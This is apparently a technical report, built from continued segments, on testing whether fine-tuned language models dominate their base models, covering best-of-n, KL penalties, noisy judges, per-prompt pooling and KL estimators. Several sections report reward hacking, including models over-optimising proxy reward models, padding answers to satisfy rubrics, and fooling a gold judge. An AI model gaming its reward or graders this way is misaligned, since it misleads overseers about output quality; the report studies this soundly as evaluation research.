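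The HC-RLHF experiments give limited evidence about the test itself. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ set to 10%, every trained model passed the test and turned out to be safe, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. Returning no unsafe models in 30 independent trials would put the failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, but these trials resampled the same data.

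In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B under five cost limits, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF did not meet the two strictest, −9 and −12. The researchers ran only one trial at each limit, which they say is too few to judge Safe RLHF's failure rate.

The developer could test dominance with the same held-out design by scoring both models and using the minimum-t test instead of the bound on the average. With 4,000 outputs from each model on separate prompts, that test has 80% power to detect a gap of about 2.8 percentage points near the median.

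## Does dominance on a measured score carry over to real outcomes?

A fine-tuned model can dominate its base model on the score that guided its training without being any better for users. Two standard ways of optimising a score automatically produce first-order dominance on that score, whatever it measures. A developer therefore needs to know whether the improvement carries over to other scores and to real outcomes.

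### Dominance by construction

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs from the base model for each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the developer can also fine-tune the model on the selected outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2.

Let F(t) be the CDF of the base model's scores on one prompt. The best-of-n output scores at or below t only if all n outputs do, so its CDF is F(t)ⁿ. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this result. Since F(t) is between 0 and 1, F(t)ⁿ ≤ F(t) at every threshold, which is first-order dominance. If every prompt had the base model's score distribution from the four-level rubric example, best-of-4 would cut the share of high-severity outputs from 4% to about 0.0003%, with a KL divergence from the base model of at most 0.64 nats.

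Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar property. For each prompt x, the policy that earns the most reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that π* dominates the base model on r, fix a prompt and a threshold t. Let A be the average of exp(r/β) over base outputs with rewards at or below t, and B the average over those with higher rewards. The new CDF is then

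F*(t) = F(t)A / [F(t)A + (1 − F(t))B].

A is at most exp(t/β) and B is at least exp(t/β), so the denominator is at least A and F*(t) ≤ F(t). With the rubric scores as rewards and β = 1, the share of high-severity outputs falls from 4% to 0.25%, and the share below the safe level falls from 30% to 10.7%.

Both methods multiply each output's probability by a factor that never falls as the score rises, and any method that does this produces first-order dominance. The two methods can coincide, but Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous rewards, they do so only if the base model's CDF is exp((t − b)/(β(n − 1))) up to a highest reward b. Best-of-n multiplies the density at t by nF(t)ⁿ⁻¹, which for this CDF is n·exp((t − b)/β), the same exponential factor as in π*.

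Real training may not reach this ideal. The formula treats every prompt separately, but Beirami and colleagues note that in practice developers can only maximise an average over a set of prompts. Because one network answers all the prompts, a change that raises the reward on most of them can lower it on others.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing one training run with a weak penalty to several successive runs with a stronger penalty, each starting from the previous run's result. In theory, both procedures produce the same policy. They reached similar rewards on the reward model, but the successive runs achieved a significantly higher true reward. Identical policies would have had identical true rewards, so at least one procedure did not reach the policy that theory predicts.

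A dominance test on the training score is a reasonable check that training worked, but passing it is weak evidence of output quality. Even if the score were a random number attached to each output, best-of-n would produce perfect dominance on it without improving the outputs.

### When dominance carries over

Let H(t | s) be the probability that an output with training score s has a true score at or below t. For a given prompt, best-of-n and the ideal policy change how often each training score occurs, but not the mix of outputs at each score. Each model's CDF of the true score at t is therefore the average of H(t | s) over that model's training scores. If H(t | s) never increases with s for any t, first-order dominance on the training score carries over to the true score. Real fine-tuning can change the mix of outputs at each score, so this result also requires that fine-tuned outputs be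 no worse than base outputs with the same training score.

If the training score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are both normally distributed, the condition holds and dominance carries over with a smaller margin. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for this case, in which the true score rises by half as much as the training score when the true score and noise have equal variance.

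Errors concentrated on a few outputs are more dangerous. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a base model that rarely produces bad outputs and a judge that wrongly scores them highest. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, with a true score of −1 and a judge's score of 1, while good outputs score 0 on both. The judge looks accurate on the base model's outputs, with a mean squared error of only 0.004. But under the ideal policy, 13% of outputs are bad with β = 0.2, and 96% are bad with β = 0.1. The trained model dominates the base on the judge's score but is dominated by it on the true score.

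Checking the judge on more base outputs is an inefficient way to fix the problem, because even 1,000 of them may contain no bad ones. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the problem persisted when they corrected the judge with labelled base outputs, but lessened when they corrected it with outputs that training might come to favour.

### Over-optimised reward models

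Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation against an imperfect reward model can go before it becomes harmful. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the 100,000 output pairs it labelled, then optimised against the proxies with best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

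With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the average gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. If these curves continue to hold, the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Beyond that point, the average gold score is below the base model's, which rules out dominance of either order. Best-of-n still dominates on the proxy score throughout.

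Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

More preference data increases the gain in gold reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in average gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, doubling the gain would require raising that number to about its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

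*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, the average true reward (the gold score) changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on the kind of error in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every output. This proxy ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the true reward.

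Gains on a measured score can fail to carry over by a wide margin. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions, using another model to check each answer against a list of criteria. They asked three leading models from different companies to compare the trained model with its base. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the criteria, but preferred the base on 78.4% when they were not.

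The ratings on a seven-point scale, given without the criteria, suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. If the judges are right, the drop in average overall quality rules out dominance on overall quality, however much the model improved on the criteria. The judges are models, and Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run per setting, but all three judges agreed on the direction of every change.

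In the other study, *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's training reward rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. A right-or-wrong score has only one threshold that matters, so the base model dominates the trained model on accuracy in this sample.

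Dominance on a score from a judge that was not used in training is much better evidence than dominance on the training score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends using a stronger judge from a different model family and prompts unlike those in training. But the two judges may share weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders in reinforcement learning, describes an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges also fooled the gold judge, reaching an 89.6% win rate in creative writing. Wherever possible, the second score should measure an outcome that does not depend on a judge model's opinion, such as whether code runs or whether an expert finds the instructions in a harmful answer usable.

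### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep a model close to outputs on which its reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail to do this if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows.

Suppose the reward model overrates an output by more than t with probability 1/t². Then only one in 100 million of the base model's outputs has an error above 10,000. A policy that produces such outputs once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains at least about 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. If the errors are above a million, the policy needs to produce such outputs only once in 100,000 times for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to about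 0.00015 nats. By making the outputs rarer and their errors larger, the policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence.

This policy dominates the base model on reward because it moves probability only to outputs with extremely high rewards. Its average true quality is almost unchanged, but the few outputs it makes more likely could be worthless or dangerous.

If the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the policy with errors above 10,000 would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is itself light-tailed with no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's average true quality without limit.

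Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards of 16,000 outputs from Llama 2 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. When they searched for token sequences with very high rewards, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against extreme errors in those models, though later reward models may differ. The independence assumption is also doubtful, as they acknowledge. Their theorem shows that harmful policies with a tiny KL divergence exist, but not that training would find them.

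Bounded scores, such as a rubric level or a classifier's probability, can't have heavy-tailed errors, but they can still be badly wrong about a rare kind of output. This happened in the example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, where the judge's error was never more than 2.

### Rescaling the score

First-order dominance depends only on how scores are ranked, so any strictly increasing rescaling preserves it. A rescaling can create dominance only if it merges different scores into one, as rounding does.

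Only some rescalings of a score preserve second-order dominance. Increasing, concave rescalings always do, because an evaluator who is risk-averse about the new score is then risk-averse about the old one too. Other rescalings can remove it. Suppose a classifier gives every output of the fine-tuned model a 10% probability of being harmful, while half of the base model's outputs get 1% and half get 20%. If the score is minus the probability, the fine-tuned model dominates at second order, because its score is constant and its average is slightly better (−0.10 against −0.105). If the score is instead the negative logarithm of the probability, which Nitsure and colleagues used for their separate toxicity metrics, the fine-tuned model no longer dominates, because its average is 2.3 and the base model's is 3.1, even though the classifier's probabilities are the same.

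The researcher should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, and have a reason for its spacing. If no spacing is clearly right, a first-order claim is safer.

### Noisy judges

A judge that favours neither model can still make one falsely appear to dominate the other. Model C from the four-level rubric produces more high-severity outputs than its base (5% against 4%) but fewer medium-severity ones (3% against 6%). Suppose that, for both models, the judge mislabels 30% of high-severity outputs as medium and 30% of medium-severity outputs as high. It then labels 4.4% of Model C's outputs as high severity, against 4.6% of the base model's. Model C already did better at the other thresholds, so it now appears to dominate at first order, and a larger sample would strengthen the apparent evidence for this false conclusion.

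Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove a general result of this kind. If one distribution has a higher mean than another, there is always some independent noise that, added to both, gives the first one first-order dominance. For a fine-tuned model with true CDF F₁, a base model with true CDF F₀ and noise with density f, the measured gap at threshold s is

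∫ [F₀(t) − F₁(t)] f(s − t) dt.

The measured gap at each threshold is a weighted average of the true gaps at all thresholds. The unweighted integral of the true gaps equals the difference in means. If the noise is spread widely enough, the weights are nearly equal over the range where the CDFs differ, so the measured gap has the same sign as the difference in means, even at thresholds where the true gap has the opposite sign.

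Noise can quickly hide a rare failure, as in the following example. Every base output has a true score of 0. After fine-tuning, 99% of outputs have a true score of 0.5, but 1% fail badly and score −5. The judge adds normally distributed noise to these scores. The table gives the largest amount by which the fine-tuned model's measured CDF exceeds the base model's.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Largest violation, per million outputs |
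|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 9,200 |
| 2 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 330 |
| 5 | 2 |

With a standard deviation of 5, the violation is far too small to detect. With 12,000 outputs per model, the minimum-t test would even establish dominance between about −8 and 8 about four times in five. That range contains the middle 90% of the base model's measured scores and every threshold at which the true scores violate dominance.

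Normal noise never removes the violation completely in this example, because the fine-tuned model's worst true score is below the base model's. Pomatto and colleagues show that only noise with thicker tails can do that, and it may have to be very large. For a bet that pays $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, they construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes the bet dominate not betting. A competent judge is unlikely to have noise this large relative to the scores. But a developer can be misled without complete dominance, because they couldn't detect a violation of a few outputs per million in any ordinary sample.

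Second-order dominance has the same weakness. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if two distributions have equal means, adding suitable noise to both makes the one with lower variance second-order dominate the other. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends these results to dominance of every order.

If the fine-tuned model truly dominates, adding the same independent noise to both models' scores preserves that dominance. A violation on a noisy score is therefore evidence of a true violation, while a pass may reflect little more than a higher average. This holds only if the noise is unrelated to the model and to the kind of output. For example, a judge that is systematically lenient towards long answers could create or hide a violation.

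Averaging several ratings of each output reduces the noise. In the example, averaging six or seven independent ratings per output would lower the standard deviation from 5 to 2 and raise the measured violation from 2 to 2,400 per million. Repeated ratings from one judge model help less if it makes the same mistake each time. For the worst outputs, it is probably better to have people check every output that any judge rates near the bottom of the scale.

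### Dominance on average and on each prompt

Even with a perfect judge, a model can dominate its base on the pooled scores but still be much worse on some prompts. Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary questions and 5% are medical emergencies, and each answer is either acceptable or dangerous.

| Share of dangerous answers | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 4% | 2% |
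| Medical emergencies | 2% | 10% |
| All prompts | 3.9% | 2.4% |

The fine-tuned model dominates on the pooled scores, although it is five times as likely to give a dangerous answer in an emergency. If emergencies made up more than 20% of prompts, the base model would dominate instead. A developer who tests on ordinary traffic and then sells the model to hospitals therefore can't rely on the original result.

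Dominance on every prompt would remove this problem, because it guarantees dominance on any mixture of those prompts. Dominance on every mixture also implies dominance on every prompt, since a mixture can consist of a single prompt. Best-of-n and the ideal KL-penalised policy dominate the base model on every prompt when measured by the training score, but most tests and training methods, including the RAD method of Chittepu and colleagues, address only dominance pooled across prompts.

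Pooling reward-model scores across prompts is also a problem because the scores may not be comparable from one prompt to another. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the standard training objective depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A model that added 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would therefore fit the data equally well.

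Suppose two prompts are equally common. The base model gets rewards of 1 and 0 on them, and the fine-tuned model gets 0 and 2, so the fine-tuned model dominates on the pooled rewards. If the reward model added 5 to the reward for every answer to the first prompt, its preferences between answers to the same prompt would not change. But the base model would get 6 and 0 and the fine-tuned model 5 and 2, so the fine-tuned model would no longer have first-order dominance. Subtracting the base model's average reward on each prompt from both models' rewards removes this arbitrary offset. The base model then has 0 on both prompts and the fine-tuned model has −1 and 2, which also shows that the fine-tuned model does worse on the first prompt.

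Testing every prompt separately usually takes too many outputs. At the earlier figure of 7,700 outputs per model for each prompt, for a gap of two percentage points, 1,000 prompts would take 7.7 million outputs per model. A more practical option is to divide the prompts into groups in advance, by topic, language or type of user, and require dominance in every group, which needs no correction for multiple testing. With ten groups and a gap of two points in each, 80% power overall takes about 16,600 outputs per group from each model, or 166,000 per model. Pooling prompts within a group can still hide harm on some of them, so the groups should separate out the prompts on which the developer most suspects that fine-tuning did harm.

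## How precisely can KL divergence be measured, and what does it guarantee about outcomes?

A developer who has both models' token probabilities can estimate the KL divergence between them without scoring any outputs, often from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. A small KL divergence limits how common any kind of failure can become, including kinds that nobody has thought to measure. But the limit is weak for rare failures. With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, a failure rate could rise from 0.01% to about 2.3%.

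### The plain estimator

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The log ratio for an output is therefore a sum over its tokens:

log [π₁(y) / π₀(y)] = Σ log [π₁(token | earlier text) / π₀(token | earlier text)].

To estimate KL divergence, the developer samples outputs from the fine-tuned model, computes each token's probability under both models, adds up the log ratios for each output, and averages the totals. The estimate is unbiased because KL divergence is the expected value of this total over the fine-tuned model's outputs. Its variance is the variance of a single output's total divided by the number of outputs.

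In the first section's example, fine-tuning raised the probability of a good output from 50% to 75%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.13 nats. The log ratio is 0.41 for the good output and −0.69 for the bad one, with a standard deviation of 0.48. An estimate from a single sampled output is negative a quarter of the time, although KL divergence can't be negative. Even with 100 outputs, the standard error is 0.048, more than a third of the true value.

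### An estimator that is never negative

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes a correction that many training libraries now use. Let r be π₀(y)/π₁(y), the ratio the other way up. Its average over the fine-tuned model's outputs is 1, because weighting each output by π₁ cancels the denominator and leaves the base model's probabilities, which add up to 1. (This requires that the fine-tuned model can produce everything the base model can.) Adding r − 1 to each log ratio therefore leaves the average unchanged, and each output contributes

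r − 1 − log r,

which is never negative because log r is at most r − 1. The noise partly cancels, since outputs with a low log ratio have a high r. In the example, the two contributions become 0.07 and 0.31. Their average is still 0.13, but the standard deviation falls from 0.48 to 0.10.

Schulman tested both estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation for a single sample fell from 20 times the true value to 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats it fell only from 2 times to 1.7 times.

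The corrected estimator loses its advantage when the models are further apart. If the log ratios are normally distributed and the KL divergence is K, the variance per output is 2K for the plain estimator and e^(2K) − 1 − 2K for the corrected one. The correction then reduces the variance only if K is below about 0.63 nats. Above that, the corrected estimator depends more and more on rare outputs that the base model would have produced far more often than the fine-tuned model does.

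### Averaging over every possible next token

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise differently. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position in a sampled output, but the plain estimator uses only the probability of the token that was drawn. The paper's estimator replaces that token's log ratio with the average over all possible next tokens, which is the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position, and adds up these values along the output. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation, after the theorem that replacing a random quantity with its average, given part of the data, cannot raise its variance.

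The new estimator is unbiased and never negative. It gives the exact KL divergence for each prompt when every output is a single token. For longer outputs, the remaining noise comes from the random sampling of earlier tokens.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a version of GPT-2 that wrote film reviews, before and after further fine-tuning to make the reviews positive. They sampled 4,000 outputs for each of 512 prompts. The table shows the average estimate over all the prompts and how much it varied from sample to sample.

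| Estimator | Average estimate (nats) | Standard deviation, 1 output per prompt | Standard deviation, 10 outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Never negative | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Same correction, best weight | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

With one output for each of the 512 prompts, the plain estimator's 95% interval would be about 0.3 nats, or 5%, either side of the estimate. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator reached the same precision with roughly half as many outputs. For an interval of 0.1 nats either side, the plain estimator would need about 5,000 outputs and the Rao–Blackwellised one about 2,400. These figures cover only the randomness in sampling outputs, because the prompts were fixed.

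The never-negative estimator did much worse, averaging 0.48 nats too low, so r averaged about 0.52 in the sample instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability, but missing a few outputs with enormous values of r would have the same effect. They did find that the estimator was least stable on neutral and negative prompts, where the fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that the original model would have been much more likely to write.

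Amini and colleagues state that the Rao–Blackwellised estimator never has a higher variance than the plain one. This is true at each token position, but not always for the sum over positions. Suppose the base model answers "Yes" half the time and "No" with one of three equally likely reasons the other half. Fine-tuning removes two of the reasons and scales up everything else, so the fine-tuned model answers "Yes" 75% of the time and "No" with the remaining reason 25% of the time. Every output it can still produce is 1.5 times as probable as before, so the plain estimator gives the exact KL divergence, 0.41 nats, from a single output. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator gives 0.13 nats for "Yes" and 1.23 for "No". Fine-tuning that mostly filters out bad outputs could resemble this case, so it is worth computing both standard errors from the sample.

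### Limits of the estimates

All three estimators require token probabilities, and the Rao–Blackwellised one requires the full next-token distributions, so an outside auditor who receives only text cannot use them. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows that a standard method of bounding KL divergence from samples alone cannot give a high-confidence lower bound above about log N from N samples, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 outputs. Samples alone cannot give any upper bound, because the fine-tuned model might, once in a million outputs, produce text that the base model could never produce, which would make the KL divergence infinite.

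Access to probabilities helps, but a sample can still miss rare outputs that contribute much of the KL divergence, because log ratios have no upper limit. Suppose one output in 10,000 from the fine-tuned model is a fixed string of 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives each of those tokens a probability of about e⁻¹⁰. The log ratio for that output is about 10,000 nats, so it adds about 1 nat to the KL divergence. A sample of 1,000 outputs would miss it 90% of the time. Without a limit on the log ratios, no sample gives a useful upper confidence bound on the KL divergence, for the same reason that Bahadur and Savage's theorem rules out such bounds on average harm.

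The estimate also depends on which prompts are used. If fine-tuning changes nothing on 99% of prompts and produces a KL divergence of 10 nats on the rest, the average is 0.1 nats. An evaluation set that leaves out the affected 1% would give an estimate of zero.

Developers should also check whether a reported figure is per token or per output. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token output. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) recommend considering the total, and their experiment, described below, shows why.

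The probabilities may also not belong to the model that wrote the outputs. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute probabilities for training with another. Both load the same weights, but they give the same token different probabilities because they differ in numerical precision and in the order of additions, according to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the difference while training a small Qwen model. It was small on average, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by close to 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

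These differences add up over an output. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the mismatch grew with response length when they used BF16, the most common 16-bit number format for training. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16, another 16-bit format that rounds more finely.

The effect on the plain estimator is easy to work out. If π₁′ is the fine-tuned model as the text-generating program runs it, the average log ratio over its outputs is

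average of log [π₁(y) / π₀(y)] = KL(π₁′ ‖ π₀) − KL(π₁′ ‖ π₁).

The estimate is therefore too low by the KL divergence between the two versions of the same model. This error hardly matters if the fine-tuned model's true divergence from its base is several nats, but it could matter if it is 0.1 nats.

A flat KL estimate also doesn't prove that training is going well. In one training run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, the mismatch caused the reward to fall from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while KL estimates between the model before and after each batch of updates stayed almost flat.

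Sampling settings can cause a larger error. With top-p sampling, the program discards the least likely tokens at each step and draws from the rest. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reported probabilities then differ from those used to draw the token. This makes the never-negative estimator misleading. When the tokens come from another source, its result is still a nonnegative measure of difference but no longer estimates KL divergence in either direction, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. If tokens are discarded from both models, the true KL divergence becomes infinite when the fine-tuned model still uses a token that the cutoff removes from the base model.

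### From KL divergence to failure rates

Suppose that someone sorts all possible outputs into failures and non-failures, by any rule at all. Let p₁ and p₀ be the two models' failure rates. The probability of a particular failure is the failure rate times that output's share of all failures, so its log ratio is the log ratio of the failure rates plus the log ratio of the shares. The same is true of non-failures. Averaging over the fine-tuned model's outputs gives

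KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) = d(p₁, p₀) + p₁ × (KL among failures) + (1 − p₁) × (KL among non-failures),

where

d(p₁, p₀) = p₁ log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

is the KL divergence between the two failure rates. The other two terms cannot be negative, so

d(p₁, p₀) ≤ KL(π₁ ‖ π₀).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the inequality also covers random processing, so a noisy judge doesn't invalidate the result. The result also applies to failure rates pooled across prompts when the KL divergence is averaged over the same prompts.

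The table shows the highest failure rate that the inequality allows.

| KL divergence (nats) | Base failure rate of 1 in 10,000 | Base failure rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 16% | 9.5% |
| 9.2 | 100% | 71% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 100% |

No other inequality could tighten these figures, because a fine-tuned model can reach them. If it made every failure 226 times as likely, and all other outputs slightly less likely in equal proportion, it would have a KL divergence of 0.1 nats and a failure rate of 2.3%.

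At a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, making the base model's failures 100 times rarer only halves the fine-tuned model's highest possible failure rate. The developer has to know the base model's failure rate to calculate that limit. If all they know is that 10,000 base outputs contained no failures, the base rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, and the fine-tuned model's rate could be as high as 2.8%.

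The KL divergence would have to be below 0.00004 nats to guarantee that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 no more than doubles. Useful fine-tuning usually produces a much larger divergence. The film-review model's was 6.76 nats, which would allow a rate of 1 in 10,000 to rise above 70%. If a judge can recognise the failure, counting failures in a sample of outputs gives a much tighter limit. Finding none in 10,000 outputs would put the rate below about 0.03%.

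Pinsker's inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës also cover, implies that no outcome's probability can differ between the models by more than √(KL/2). So for any score and at any threshold, the fine-tuned model's CDF can exceed the base model's by at most that amount. To guarantee that no violation of dominance exceeds two percentage points, the KL divergence would have to be at most 0.0008 nats. At 0.1 nats, the limit is 22 percentage points.

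Adding up the KL divergence limits for successive rounds of fine-tuning doesn't give a limit on the total divergence from the original model. Suppose one round raises a failure rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 and the next raises it to 2.3%, with no other changes. The KL divergences of the two rounds are 0.0006 and 0.1 nats, but the final model is 0.26 nats from the original. Cohen and colleagues give a more extreme case in which two of the three divergences are tiny and the third is infinite. A developer should therefore measure each version's divergence from the original base model.

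### Limiting the largest ratio

Rare failures need a limit on the largest probability ratio instead of the average log ratio. If no output is more than R times as probable under the fine-tuned model as under the base model, adding up the probabilities of all failures gives

p₁ ≤ R × p₀.

If R = 2, fine-tuning can at most double the rate of any failure, including rare failures and ones nobody has thought of. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the largest probability ratio for any set of outputs equals the largest ratio for a single output, so no tighter limit holds for every kind of failure.

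KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest ratio are Rényi divergences of order 1 and order infinity, respectively. For the same two models, the divergence never decreases as the order increases. The next table compares what a limit of 0.1 nats guarantees at three orders.

| Quantity limited to 0.1 nats | Highest rate for a failure at 1 in 10,000 in the base model |
|---|---|
| Average log ratio (KL divergence, order 1) | 2.3% |
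| Log of the average ratio (order 2) | 0.33% |
| Log of the largest ratio (order infinity) | 0.011% |

For this reason, *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) recommends Rényi divergences for uncertainty about a distribution's tails. If the divergence is known at several orders, *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) shows how to choose the order that gives the tightest limit for a particular event. Using only order infinity is valid but can give a much looser limit.

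Sampling can't establish the largest ratio, because the output with that ratio may never appear in the sample. But some methods limit the ratio by design. Best-of-n sampling, for example, always returns one of n outputs from the base model, so the chance that it returns a failure is at most n times the base model's failure rate, even if the scorer gives failures the highest scores.

If rewards are bounded, the ideal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also has a limited ratio between each output's probability and its probability under the base model. With the rubric scores as rewards and β = 1, the earlier example's policy makes no output more than 1.28 times as probable as the base model does, because 70% of the base model's outputs already have the top score. This limit applies only to the ideal policy, which training may not reach.

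*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing the risk that a model reproduces copyrighted text, can cap each token's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability under a safer model as the text is generated. These multiples multiply together, which limits the ratio for the whole output. The paper mostly uses KL divergence instead, on the grounds that a worst-case limit is too restrictive for copyright. The restriction is severe for long outputs. If a developer wants a total ratio of at most 2 over 1,000 tokens and divides the allowance evenly, no token can be more than 0.07% more probable at any step than under the safer model.

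### Why KL divergence is easier to estimate

Rare failures usually have little effect on KL divergence, so it is easy to estimate but a poor safeguard against them. Suppose fine-tuning raises a failure rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 and changes nothing else. Failures have a log ratio of log 1,000, or 6.9, but make up only 0.0001 of the outputs, so they contribute 0.0007 nats. The other outputs become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.0001, so the KL divergence is about 0.0006 nats.

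A sample of 1,000 outputs from this model has a 90% chance of containing no failures. The plain estimate of the KL divergence would then be −0.0001 nats, which is wrong by only 0.0007, but the developer would have no sign that failures had become a thousand times as common.

The quantities that protect better against rare failures are harder to estimate because they depend more on those failures. In this example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 0.095 nats, about 160 times the KL divergence, and nearly all of it comes from the failures. A sample without any failures would give an estimate close to zero. The log of the largest ratio, 6.9, comes entirely from the failures. For a fixed number of samples, a developer can have a precise estimate or strong protection against rare failures, but usually not both. Best-of-n and *Anchored Decoding* avoid this problem by limiting the ratio without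 estimating it.

### Neither dominance nor a small KL divergence implies the other

Best-of-n sampling always produces first-order dominance on the score it uses, as an earlier section showed. Its KL divergence from the base model is also easy to derive for a continuous score. Let u be the fraction of base outputs that score lower than a given output, so u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for the base model. The best of n outputs has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and its average log ratio is

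∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n. With n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound for language models, although researchers have often treated it as exact. If a prompt has two equally likely outputs, for example, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, and the KL divergence is about 0.69 nats. It cannot exceed that for any n, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each individual output is improbable, as is usual for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats when n is 16 and δ is one in a million.

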